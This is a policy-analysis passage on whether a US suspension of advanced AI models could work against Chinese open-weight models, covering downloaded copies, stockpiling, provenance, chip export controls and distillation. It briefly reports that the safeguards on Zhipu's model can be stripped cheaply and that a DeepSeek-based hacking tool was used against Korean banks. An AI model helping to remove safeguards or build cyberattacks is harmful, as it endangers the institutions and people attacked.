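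A ban limited to federal contracts and critical infrastructure would not cover most of the use that the committees investigated. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. A company with both federal and private customers could also keep using a Chinese model for its private work.

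The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the inquiry, which began in April, also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairmen found that companies choose Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. A suspension of advanced American models would increase demand for Chinese ones. Developing American open-weight models would not help much, because the suspension would have to cover them too if they were equally capable.

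### Open-weight models and the border

Airbnb runs its Qwen models on computers in the US. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer, so a tariff on payments to foreign AI providers would have collected nothing from them. Blocking Chinese websites would not have stopped the copies they were already running.

A steel importer owes the CBAM charge on every shipment, but an AI model can be downloaded once and then run domestically without further imports. Suppose Americans use 3 trillion tokens a month from a Chinese model, and the US government charges $10 per million tokens on imported AI services. If all the tokens come from servers in China, the charge raises $30 million a month. If American companies run downloaded copies in the US instead, the charge raises nothing, even though Americans use the model just as much.

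Users can also stock up before a ban takes effect, as they did with halons, which are used to put out fires. UNEP estimated that the world would have about 66,000 tonnes of one halon in stock at the end of 1993, enough to maintain existing equipment for at least 40 years. Unlike halon, a downloaded model isn't used up, and its owner can copy it. But it falls behind newer models, so a ban on new downloads could still reduce the use of foreign AI over time, except among people willing to get around the ban with a virtual private network or a portable drive.

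Copies are also hard to recognise. The chairmen warn that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A bill of materials would help with honest suppliers, but if a supplier left the model off the list, inspectors would have to compare the model's behaviour or parameters with those of known models.

To control downloaded copies, the government would have to regulate their use within the country instead of at the border. It could ban cloud companies from hosting the suspended class of models, whoever developed them. This would probably work for companies such as Airbnb, which rent their computing from large suppliers and have a reputation to protect. It would work less well for a small group with its own computers, since running a model takes far less computing than training it. A ban could stop most ordinary business use but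 miss some of the people the government was most worried about.

Open-weight models can also undermine the reason for a suspension. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen report that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to the company but does not stop them from downloading its models.

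### Foreign development for foreign markets

An import ban, like a charge, would not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China and selling it in Brazil, even if the ban were perfectly enforced. AI used abroad can also harm a country that bans the service. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Korean companies using DeepSeek would not have prevented an attack from abroad.

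A suspension could even help foreign developers expand, because chips that American companies stopped buying would become cheaper or easier to get elsewhere. Governments have more control over who gets these chips than the EU has over the fuel that other countries burn, because only a few countries make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Export controls could keep the surplus chips from going to foreign developers.

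The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for this too. Its members had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members, discourage the export of technology for making them, and refuse new subsidies for such exports.

Export controls on chips would slow foreign development rather than stop it. Foreign companies would still have the chips they already own, and developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a company could train a model that would at first have needed eight times as many chips as it had. A country cut off from foreign chips also has more reason to make its own.

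A suspension might also slow foreign developers by denying them new outputs from American models to train on. The chairmen argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from training Chinese models on such outputs, often obtained through fraudulent accounts. If they are right, withdrawing the best American models would reduce the leakage of AI development, but nobody has measured by how much, and developers could keep using outputs they had already collected.

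Chip controls also depend on every major supplier taking part. Trager and colleagues point to existing agreements on weapons technology, whose members tell each other which sales they have refused so that a buyer can't go to another member. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for chips and chipmaking machines. If the US refused to sell a machine and another supplier sold an equivalent one, the US would lose the sale and the foreign developer would still get its chips.
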